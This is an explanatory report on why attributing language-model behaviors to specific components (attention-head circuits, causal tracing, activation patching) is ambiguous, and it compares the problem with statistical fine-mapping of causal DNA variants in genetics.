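# Why localizing behaviors to specific model components is often ambiguous

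## What does it mean to say that a behavior sits in one part of a model?

In language model research, localization means trying to tie a model's behavior to particular parts inside it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern its predictions, so there is no program to read that would explain why a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, often answer such questions by naming a location, such as the middle layers for a fact or a couple of dozen attention heads for a grammatical skill. How far one can trust such an answer depends first on what it means, and researchers use much the same words for at least four different claims.

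### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test case, the list is 768 numbers long. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; some authors write "feed-forward network"), and both of these add to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and everything that one layer passes to another goes through it. For one layer at one token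 position, leaving out some rescaling steps,

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of all the heads + output of the MLP block,

where the MLP block takes its input after the heads have made their additions.

An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at earlier tokens and adding a transformed version of what it reads at the current token. Some of the head's weights determine which tokens it reads from, and others determine what information it moves. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each value between the nonlinear function and the second matrix belongs to a neuron. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines a neuron as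 a pair of weight vectors, one that sets which input pattern activates it and one that sets what it then adds to the stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any single dimension of an activation vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

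A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular prompt, so changing an activation affects only that run, while changing a weight changes the model itself.

In this report, a component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately: a layer, an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or an edge between two of these. The additive structure of the residual stream makes such interventions practical, because a researcher can subtract one head's contribution and leave the other terms of the sum in place. But it also makes localization ambiguous, because later parts of the model receive exactly the same input no matter which of two heads in a layer adds a given vector.

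Neurons, heads and layers may also not be the right units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into them. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things; Mueller and colleagues imagine one that responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A behavior may then depend on a weighted mixture of many neurons and not be located in any single one.

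### Indirect objects and 26 heads

The best-known localization of a whole behavior comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

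They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive value means that the model favors Mary. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, a difference of *d* makes Mary e^*d* times as likely as John. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name was more likely than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the same model on the task, presumably because of different prompts or a stricter criterion of success. The behavior that a researcher sets out to locate depends partly on the prompts and the score.

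Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out the behavior. Seeing what a circuit does by itself requires switching off the rest of the model. This is usually done by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with something uninformative and observing what the model loses. The crudest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, so Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced each activation with its average over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice. Other studies copy in the activation from a different input.

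GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues traced influence backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes match the recipe. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next group attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Of the other four classes, two help detect the repetition, one makes the right answer less likely, and one consists of backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing.

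The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues also give the circuit's size as 1.1%, counting each head at each token position separately, so the same finding can look fairly diffuse or very localized. Neither figure covers the MLP blocks, which the main experiments left intact. In early trials, removing any one MLP block except the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. The list of 26 therefore localizes the behavior only among the attention heads.

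The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when everything outside it is ablated. Here the circuit's mean logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. That is a good result, but it does not single out this circuit, because a smaller one without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer differed from the model's score by only 0.1.

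Wang and colleagues use a toy case to show that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an account that names only one omits half of what the model uses. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed this test when heads were removed at random or class by class, while the smaller circuit failed. But even the 26-head circuit is incomplete, despite an unusually thorough investigation, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the scores of the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect.

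### Four claims in one phrase

A single fact is a simpler case than a grammatical skill, and it shows more clearly how many things "located here" can mean. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" when completing a sentence about the Space Needle. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) added random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle", and the probability fell to 0.001. This shows that the model retrieves the answer from the name of the building, but not where in the model the fact is stored.

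One possible claim is that information about the answer can be read from a certain place in the model. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the city from the activations at one layer and position. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Mueller and colleagues warn that parts of a network often correlate with a concept without having any causal role in its use.

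A second claim is that the output depends on the place. To test this, researchers can change the activation there and see whether "Seattle" becomes less likely, or restore it in a damaged run, as causal tracing does, and see whether "Seattle" becomes likely again. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing and found strong effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name and, less surprisingly, in the late layers at the end of the prompt.

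Both of these concern activations, which do not outlast the prompt, so neither is yet a claim about storage. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights. Meng and colleagues proposed that the weights of middle-layer MLP blocks work as a memory that takes in a vector representing the subject and outputs the subject's properties, and that attention heads later carry the result to the end of the sentence. A more specific theory assigns each fact to a handful of "knowledge neurons". In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) suggest that this assumption may be too rigid. In any case, a claim about weights needs separate evidence, since an activation can be indispensable at a point where the weights hold nothing about Seattle and only pass the information along.

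The fourth claim is that the component is the best place to edit the model to change the behavior. Meng and colleagues could rewrite the weights of one MLP layer so that the model's output placed the Space Needle in Paris, which seemed to support their account of where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues later found that tracing results were almost useless for choosing which layer to edit, and hypothesized that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

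An invented example shows how all four answers can differ within one model. Suppose that only the MLP block in layer 6 has weights that link the Space Needle to Seattle. What a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a probe at the last subject token will find the city after layers 6, 10 and 15. Suppose also that a head in layer 16 copies the city to the end of the prompt. The output then depends on the block in layer 6, on that head, and on the stream at every layer between them. To make the model answer "Paris", someone could rewrite layer 6 or make layer 9 add a vector large enough to outweigh "Seattle". Suppose the layer 9 edit happens to disturb fewer other facts. Researchers could then measure correctly and still report different locations for the fact: it is readable over a long stretch of layers, the output depends on a chain from layer 6 to layer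 16, the fact is stored in layer 6 alone, and the best edit is in layer 9.

### What people want locations for

Zhang and colleagues describe localization as a diagnostic step that narrows the search to a manageable number of parts before anyone tries to steer or improve the model. The aims that Sharkey and colleagues list for the field include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting what they will do in new situations. These uses do not all need the same kind of location.

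To understand a behavior, a researcher mostly needs to know what the output depends on. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on an internal concept of toxicity or on a superficial cue, such as a mention of a particular demographic group. We would expect the model to behave safely on unfamiliar requests only in the first case. An auditor can start with information that is readable from the model's internals, but a signal that merely correlates with the reason for a decision could fail on the inputs that matter most. Someone who wants to correct an outdated fact needs a good place to edit, and it matters less to them where the old fact was stored.

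Removing dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon, requires the most complete localization, because researchers must find every place that stores it. If a change stops the model from giving the answer but other weights still store the knowledge, it is hidden but recoverable.

Settling which claim is at stake resolves some disagreements about location, but far from all. Two heads may pass the same test for dependence, or five layers may respond to the same edit, leaving it unclear whether one of them is the right location. Much of the work on circuits has assumed that one is. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this largely unspoken assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that each function of a model has a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism inside it. The paper argues that the hypothesis is false. If it is true, a tie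 between candidates reflects a lack of evidence, and better experiments should break it. If it is false, the tie may correctly describe the model, in which case an experiment that breaks it reflects only the experimenter's choice of method. Geneticists have long dealt with ties of the first kind, where many neighboring DNA variants show the same association with a disease but perhaps only one contributes to it.

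## How do geneticists find the causal variant among many correlated ones?

Geneticists face this problem when they try to identify which variant in a region of DNA affects a disease. A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs. The most common kind is the single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), where some people have one DNA letter and others have another. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so for most SNPs, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given letter. A genome-wide association study tests each SNP separately, across many thousands of people, for a correlation between the number of copies and a trait, such as height or a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

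For each SNP, the study produces a z-score, which is the estimated change in the trait per copy divided by the standard error of that estimate. A study may test millions of SNPs, so some will have large z-scores by chance. Geneticists therefore usually count a SNP as associated with the trait only if its z-score is beyond about 5.5 in either direction, which would happen by chance less than once in 20 million tests. They call the SNP with the strongest signal in its region the lead variant, but it often isn't the one with a biological effect.

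### Why harmless variants show associations

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches. Paired chromosomes swap segments when eggs and sperm form, so over many generations distant variants become separated, but close neighbors mostly stay together. The resulting correlation is called linkage disequilibrium. It weakens with distance, though unevenly, because swaps happen more often in some places than in others (*Fine Mapping*, an online guide). *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used real genotypes from 574 people, in which the median SNP had a correlation above 0.9 with eight others. The mean was 26, because some SNPs closely match hundreds of neighbors. Typical studies contain many pairs with correlations above 0.99, and some pairs match exactly.

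A little algebra shows what this does to an association study. If the trait and the SNP counts are all on a standard scale, then, apart from random error,

association of SNP 1 = effect of SNP 1 + (correlation of SNPs 1 and 2 × effect of SNP 2) + the same term for every other SNP.

A harmless SNP has no effect of its own, but if its correlation with a causal SNP is 0.98, it shows 98% of that SNP's association. If the causal SNP's expected z-score is 6.0, the harmless one's is about 5.9, and random error would give the harmless one the higher score in roughly one study out of four.

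When there are two causal variants, a non-causal variant can have the strongest association even without random error. Suppose two causal SNPs are uncorrelated and have equal effects, and a non-causal SNP between them has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The non-causal SNP then shows 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 times the association of either causal one. Choosing the SNP with the strongest association would therefore give the wrong answer, and a larger study would make that answer look more certain.

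The same sum can hide a causal variant if its effect and the effects of its neighbors have opposite signs. *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a probable case at FTO, a region associated with obesity. One SNP there had a p-value of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ in the ordinary test, far above the usual significance threshold. After adjustment for a known causal variant nearby, its p-value fell to 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

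Geneticists can't easily say how often the lead variant and the causal variant differ in real data, because in most regions nobody knows the causal variant. *Fine Mapping* cites a 2020 study by Weissbrod and colleagues of 49 traits in UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers' health and genetic data. Only 39% of the study's 2,225 likely causal SNPs were also lead variants. Wu and colleagues found a similar share for 48 traits, nearly all of them from UK Biobank. Their method gave 1,820 SNPs a probability above 90% of being causal, and 36% of these were lead variants.

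Both figures depend on the methods having identified the causal SNPs correctly. They also don't imply that more than 60% of lead variants are harmless, because a region with two causal variants may have only one lead variant, and about 15% of the SNPs that Wu and colleagues identified were outside any region that the association studies had flagged.

### The calculation for one causal variant

Fine-mapping is the attempt to find the causal variants behind an association. Almost all fine-mapping methods use a regression model that considers the SNPs in a region together:

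*y* = *Xb* + *e*

Here *y* lists each person's trait value, *X* is a table of genotypes with a row for each person and a column for each SNP, *b* lists the SNPs' effects, and *e* is everything else that influences the trait. In this model, a SNP is causal if its entry in *b* is not zero. Geneticists usually assume that *b* is sparse, meaning that only a few of its entries are nonzero. They need an assumption like this because a region may contain thousands of SNPs and many columns of *X* are nearly identical.

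The simplest version of the model assumes that exactly one SNP in the region has an effect. The Bayes factor for a SNP is then the probability of the observed trait values if that SNP has an effect, divided by their probability if no SNP does. What researchers want is the posterior inclusion probability, which is the probability, given the data and the model, that the SNP's effect is not zero. With one causal SNP,

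posterior inclusion probability = (prior probability × Bayes factor) ÷ (the sum of these products over all SNPs in the region).

If every SNP is equally likely to be causal before anyone looks at the data, the prior probabilities cancel and only the Bayes factors matter.

Take an invented region with four SNPs and equal priors. In a standard approximation, the logarithm of the Bayes factor rises with the square of the z-score. Let it be 0.45*z*² plus a constant that is the same for all four SNPs and therefore cancels too. (The figure of 0.45 corresponds to an assumption that true effects are typically about three times as large as the standard error.)

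| SNP | z-score | 0.45*z*² | Bayes factor relative to A | Posterior inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 16.20 | 1 | 0.558 |
| B | 5.9 | 15.66 | 0.585 | 0.327 |
| C | 5.7 | 14.62 | 0.206 | 0.115 |
| D | 3.0 | 4.05 | 0.000005 | 0.000003 |

A 95% credible set is a set of SNPs that has at least a 95% probability of containing a causal one. To build the smallest such set, a researcher starts with the most probable SNP and adds the next most probable until the total reaches 95%. SNP A has a probability of 55.8%, and A and B together reach 88.5%, so the set also includes C. SNP A, the lead variant, is the best single guess, but it is only slightly more likely than not to be causal. The set excludes SNP D, although D's z-score of 3 would count as significant in most sciences.

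This calculation does not use the correlations between the SNPs. They matter because they make the z-scores similar, and the result is sensitive to small differences between z-scores. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model*, give an example with two strongly correlated SNPs whose z-scores are 6 and 7. Their software assigns the second SNP a probability of 0.9983, so a credible set needs only that SNP. The z-scores of A and B differ by only 0.1, which gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

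### Several causal variants and the SuSiE method

The calculation above no longer applies when a region contains more than one causal variant, as many do. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues use an example with four variables to show what a good answer would look like in this case. Only variables 1 and 4 have effects, but the first two columns of *X* are identical (x₁ = x₂), and so are the last two (x₃ = x₄). No amount of data could show that variable 1 has an effect and variable 2 does not. The data can support only the conclusion that x₁ or x₂ has an effect, and that x₃ or x₄ has one.

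Most standard methods do not produce this answer. The lasso, a method for sparse regression, selects one combination of variables without assessing whether others would do equally well. The elastic net, a variation on the lasso, selects all four. Methods that first select variables and then calculate p-values for them can select the wrong variable and still give it a highly significant p-value, because they test the size of its coefficient, not whether it was the right variable to select. Methods that limit the proportion of false discoveries select nothing, because no single variable is a safe choice.

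Posterior inclusion probabilities are also ambiguous. A full Bayesian analysis gives each of the pairs {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} a probability of about one quarter, so each variable has a posterior inclusion probability of about 0.5. But each variable would also have a probability of 0.5 in the quite different case where {1, 2} and {3, 4} were the only possible pairs and were equally likely.

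Wang, Sarkar and colleagues designed a method called SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", to recover both the "or" and the "and". It treats the list of effects as a sum,

*b* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*_L,

in which each term is a vector with exactly one nonzero entry. The user chooses *L*, the largest number of causal variants that the model allows. Each term is a version of the one-variant problem, which is easy to solve if the other terms are known. They are not known, so the procedure works with estimates and improves them in turn:

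1. Set all the estimated effects to zero.
2. Choose one single-effect vector, and subtract from *y* whatever the current estimates of the other vectors predict. This leaves the part of the trait that the other vectors do not explain.
3. Test each SNP separately against that remainder, and convert the Bayes factors into probabilities, as in the table above. The new estimate of the vector is each SNP's estimated effect multiplied by its probability, so two tied SNPs receive about half of the effect each.
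4. Do the same for the other vectors, and repeat the whole cycle until the estimates stop changing.
5. Build a 95% credible set from each vector's probabilities, and discard the sets whose members are only weakly correlated.

In the four-variable example, given enough data, one vector divides its probability evenly between variables 1 and 2, and another between 3 and 4. The output is two credible sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which is exactly what the data support. Some earlier researchers used "credible set" for a single set that contains all the causal variants in a region. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants*, consider that definition less informative and harder to satisfy. With one set per effect, the number of sets also estimates the number of causal variants.

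The filter in step 5 removes sets that appear when *L* is set higher than the number of detectable effects. The surplus vectors have no effect to capture, so their probability spreads over much of the region and produces sets too large to be useful. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues define the purity of a set as the smallest absolute correlation between any two of its members, and they drop sets with a purity below 0.5. This cutoff is arbitrary, but it rarely mattered in their simulations because most sets had a purity either above 0.95 or below 0.05.

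Repeating the cycle matters because early choices can be wrong. Older stepwise methods select the lead variant, adjust for it, select the next strongest SNP, and never revisit these choices. Li and Zhou illustrate the problem with five SNPs, of which SNPs 3 and 5 are causal. SNP 4 has no effect but is correlated with both, and has the strongest signal. A stepwise method selects SNP 4 and then SNP 5, and misses SNP 3. A Bayesian method such as SuSiE gives the sets {3, 4} and {5}. SNP 4 is still the more probable member of its set, with a probability of 0.5 against 0.4 for SNP 3, so a researcher who kept only the top SNP from each set would still miss SNP 3.

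SuSiE can also start with the wrong answer. In one simulation with 1,000 SNPs, two of them causal, its first cycle produced a credible set that contained the lead variant but neither causal one. After ten cycles there were two sets, one with 3 SNPs and one with 37. Neither contained the lead variant, and each contained a causal one, although no single SNP in the set of 37 had a high probability of being causal.

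The method's performance depends heavily on the number of causal variants. In simulated regions with one causal variant, 98% of the 95% credible sets contained it, and the median set had three SNPs. In regions with five, 90% of the sets contained a causal variant, below the nominal 95%, and only 37% of the causal variants were in any set. A SNP outside every credible set may therefore still have an effect.

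Wang, Sarkar and colleagues also tried SuSiE on real data about how cells from 87 people process RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. They obtained 2,652 credible sets. Of these, 457 contained a single SNP, but the median set contained seven.

### When 95% does not mean 95%

The probability attached to a credible set holds only if the model is right. For instance, every credible set in a region with no causal variant is wrong.

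Errors often come from the table of correlations between SNPs. Privacy rules often prevent researchers from getting individual genotypes, so they work from published z-scores and estimate the correlations from a separate group of people, known as a reference panel. Zou and colleagues tested the effect of this in 600 simulated data sets based on UK Biobank genotypes. When the correlations came from the same 50,000 people as the z-scores, close to 95% of the sets of candidate variants contained a causal variant. When they came from a panel of 500 or 1,000 other people from the same population, the sets fell short of that 95% target, and the smaller panel gave notably worse results.

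A single labeling error can do more harm than a small reference panel. At each SNP, the study and the panel must count the same one of the two possible letters. Zou and colleagues simulated a region of 1,002 SNPs with one causal variant and switched the letters at one SNP that had no effect. SuSiE found the causal variant, but it also produced a second credible set around the mislabeled SNP and gave that SNP a probability of 1.00 of being causal. Correcting the labels removed the false set.

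A mismatched panel can also destroy information. Suppose the two SNPs with z-scores of 6 and 7 are perfectly correlated in the panel. They cannot be perfectly correlated in the study, because their z-scores would then be identical. Some methods nevertheless adjust the data to fit the panel, which changes both z-scores to 6.5. The SNP that was almost certainly causal before the adjustment then appears no more likely to be causal than the other.

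The assumption that only a few variants matter is another weak point. In *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024) tested fine-mapping on real data without knowing the true causes. For ten traits from UK Biobank, they ran SuSiE and another widely used program, FINEMAP, on a random 100,000 people and compared the results with those from the full group of about 366,000. Of the SNPs with a probability of being causal above 0.9 in the smaller group, 15% for SuSiE and 12% for FINEMAP fell below 0.1 in the full group, a proportion they call the replication failure rate. If the reported probabilities were accurate, only 1.8% of these high-probability SNPs for SuSiE and 2.0% for FINEMAP should have been non-causal.

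A failure to replicate might mean that the result from the larger group was wrong. To check, Cui and colleagues looked at where the SNPs were in the genome. Those that failed to replicate were much less likely than the others to be in stretches of DNA that code for proteins or seem to regulate genes, which suggests that many were false positives. But they were still in such places more often than SNPs in general, so the larger analysis probably underrated some causal SNPs.

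The likeliest explanation for the overconfidence is that many traits depend on a very large number of variants with tiny effects. In simulations where such effects accounted for 75% of the heritability due to SNPs, only about 80% of the SNPs with a probability of at least 0.9 were causal, compared with an expected 97%. Noise in the genotypes and missing causal variants, which the researchers also simulated, did not cause the problem. SuSiE-inf, the revised method that they propose, changes the model to

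*y* = *X*(*b* + *a*) + *e*,

where *b* is still sparse but *a* gives every SNP a small random effect. The method then looks only for the large effects in *b*. It reduced the replication failure rate substantially, though not to the level seen in ideal simulations. It also produced 42% fewer credible sets than SuSiE, so a good part of the apparent precision of the older method disappeared once the model allowed for small effects.

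SuSiE-inf's assumptions can also fail. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, its probabilities were reasonably accurate when the causal variants were scattered at random, but not when they were concentrated among common SNPs with many close correlates. SBayesRC, the method Wu and colleagues recommend, did better in that case. It analyzes the whole genome together and had information about which SNPs were of that kind.

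### What narrows a credible set

The simplest remedy is to study more people, because z-scores grow with the size of the study. In the example with SNPs A to D, if the number of people doubles and each squared z-score doubles with it, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.72, 0.25 and 0.03, so A and B are enough for a 95% set. Narrowing the set to A alone would take about six times the original number of people. If A and B were perfectly correlated, adding people could not separate them.

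Finding the causal variants for a whole trait requires very large samples. Wu and colleagues analyzed 48 traits and found credible sets that explained about 18% of the heritability due to SNPs. They predict that explaining more than half for an average trait would take data from 2 million people. Even then, the sets would include only about 10% of the causal variants, because most of the rest have effects too small to detect.

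People with different ancestry can provide information that a larger sample from the same population cannot. Two SNPs that almost always occur together in Europeans may be less closely linked in people of African ancestry, whose linkage disequilibrium patterns differ. In the second group, a non-causal SNP should lose some of its association with the trait, while a causal one should keep it. In *The impact of stability considerations on genetic fine-mapping* (2026), Aw, Jin and colleagues applied this idea to data on the activity of 22,720 genes in 445 people of European or African ancestry. They compared two procedures, mostly using a fine-mapping method called PICS. The usual procedure pools everyone and corrects statistically for ancestry. The alternative also analyzes subgroups, and prefers the variant that turns up in the most subgroups.

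The two procedures chose the same top variant for only 56.2% of the genes. They were about equally accurate in 2,400 simulated data sets, where the top choice was causal 64% of the time with the usual procedure and 63% with the alternative. But a variant that both procedures chose was 2.5 times as likely to be causal as one chosen by only one of them. Merging the two into a single procedure brought no such gain. Using a different approach, Cui and colleagues came to a similar recommendation, which is to run both SuSiE-inf and a revised version of FINEMAP and trust only the lower of the two probabilities for each SNP.

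Geneticists can also use what they know about the function of a piece of DNA. A SNP that changes a protein, or that has stayed the same across many species, is more likely to be causal than one in a stretch with no known role, so they can give it a higher prior probability. If two SNPs have equal Bayes factors, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors.

In the FTO region, functional information improved the ranking of candidate variants but was not enough to identify the causal one confidently. Earlier laboratory studies had identified one SNP there, rs1421085, as a cause of obesity. Both SuSiE-inf and SBayesRC put it in a credible set with four other SNPs that were almost perfectly correlated with it. SuSiE-inf wrongly ranked the lead variant first. SBayesRC, which uses functional information, ranked rs1421085 first, probably because that position has changed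 little across species, but gave it a probability of only 0.47.

To find out which variant is causal, geneticists have to change one and leave the others alone. Li and Zhou describe fine-mapping as a way to choose candidates for such experiments. They distinguish a variant that is causal in the statistical sense, because it best explains the data under the model, from one with a demonstrated biological role. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers insert thousands of short DNA sequences into cells and measure whether a one-letter difference changes the activity of an attached gene. With base editing, they change a single letter in a cell's own genome. These experiments can separate the effects of two SNPs that everyone in a study inherited together. They are slower and more expensive than statistical analysis, so geneticists try to shorten the list of candidates first. Researchers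 who study language models can intervene on components from the start.

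## How do activation patching and causal tracing assign responsibility to a component?

The standard way to intervene on a language model is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, lets the rest of the model run with that change, and measures how much the output changes. The method is also called causal mediation analysis or interchange intervention.

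### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components responsible, a researcher would:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. The clean prompt shows the behavior of interest, here "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted prompt might be "The Louvre is in".
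2. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
3. Choose a component, such as the MLP block in layer 10 at one token position.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but replace that block's output with the one from the clean run.
5. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual.
6. Compare the result with the unpatched run, for instance by the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
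7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every other component of interest.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Like the Colosseum prompt, "The Louvre is in" is an English phrase about a landmark's location. Components that only detect English, or a question about location, should therefore have similar activations in both runs, so patching them changes little. The patch picks out components that handle the difference between the Colosseum and the Louvre. Using an Italian version of the sentence as the corrupted prompt would pick out components that track the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would pick out those that select which property of the Colosseum to retrieve. A reported location for "factual recall"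 therefore applies only to the particular contrast tested.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, which copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, is denoising. Noising goes the other way and copies a corrupted activation into a clean run. If *Y* is the score and *C* is the component,

denoising effect = *Y*(corrupted prompt, with *C* from the clean run) − *Y*(corrupted prompt)

noising effect = *Y*(clean prompt) − *Y*(clean prompt, with *C* from the corrupted run)

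Denoising shows which activations restore the behavior, and noising shows which ones break it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the denoising effect by *Y*(clean prompt) − *Y*(corrupted prompt), so 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean score.

Suppose the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If copying one MLP block's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference to −1, the denoising effect is 3, or 0.375 of the 8-point gap between the prompts. If copying the block's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, the noising effect is 1, or 0.125 of that gap. Both measurements can be correct. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that noising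 and denoising estimate different causal quantities, which differ by an interaction effect that depends on the state of the other components. Noising is now the default for measuring a component's importance.

In this example, a patch that only removed the model's preference between the two cities would bring the score to 0, which is halfway to full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

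They also describe an imaginary circuit in which noising and denoising find different components. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the neuron restores the completion, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, although the circuit could not work without the head. Restoring the neuron is enough because its stored activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". The stored activation of any late component likewise reflects the effects of earlier ones,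 so the component can look sufficient on its own when a researcher restores it.

### Following a name through GPT-2 small

Patching across a whole model can show how information moves through it. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. He copied the residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer and one position at a time.

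The setup guarantees the results at both ends of the network. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the second name, so patching that position turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, the final position determines the model's answer, so patching it must also restore the answer. The experiment shows that, between these points, the information stays at the second name until about layers 7 and 8, then moves directly to the final position. Layers 7 and 8 contain the S-inhibition heads of the 26-head circuit for this task.

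But the map doesn't show what the model computes along the way, because two different mechanisms would produce the same map. In the known circuit, earlier heads detect that the name is a repeat, and the S-inhibition heads pass that on. Nanda points out that heads in layers 7 and 8 could instead copy the name itself to the end of the sentence, where later heads would exclude it from the possible answers.

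Path patching is a more selective version that changes only what one component sends to a single later component. It can show whether one head affects another directly or only through an intermediary.

### Causal tracing and the Space Needle

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a form of denoising that needs no second prompt, because the researcher damages the first one instead. It takes three runs:

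1. In the clean run, the model completes a factual prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The other words stay the same.
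3. In the restoration run, the researcher uses the noised subject again but resets the activation at one token and one layer to its clean value. The model then computes the rest as usual.

The effect of that activation is

tracing effect = p(answer | noised subject, restored activation) − p(answer | noised subject)

In the Space Needle example that Hase and colleagues traced in GPT-J, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a gap of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.45, that activation's tracing effect would be 0.449, or 49% of the gap. The prompt has nine tokens and GPT-J has 28 layers, so a full trace produces 252 effects, one for each token at each layer.

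### Ten layers at a time

Each number in the Space Needle grid comes from restoring up to ten neighboring MLP blocks at once. Meng and colleagues had found that restoring the output of a single MLP block or attention layer usually had a negligible effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored a window from four layers before the layer of interest to five layers after it. Hase and colleagues used a ten-layer window for the Space Needle example and a five-layer window for most of their work.

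Restoring several layers at once produces larger effects but lowers the resolution. A peak at layer 17 means that the MLP blocks from layer 13 to layer 22 together restored the answer. Those ten layers are about a fifth of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues mainly studied, and ten layers would be more than a third of GPT-J.

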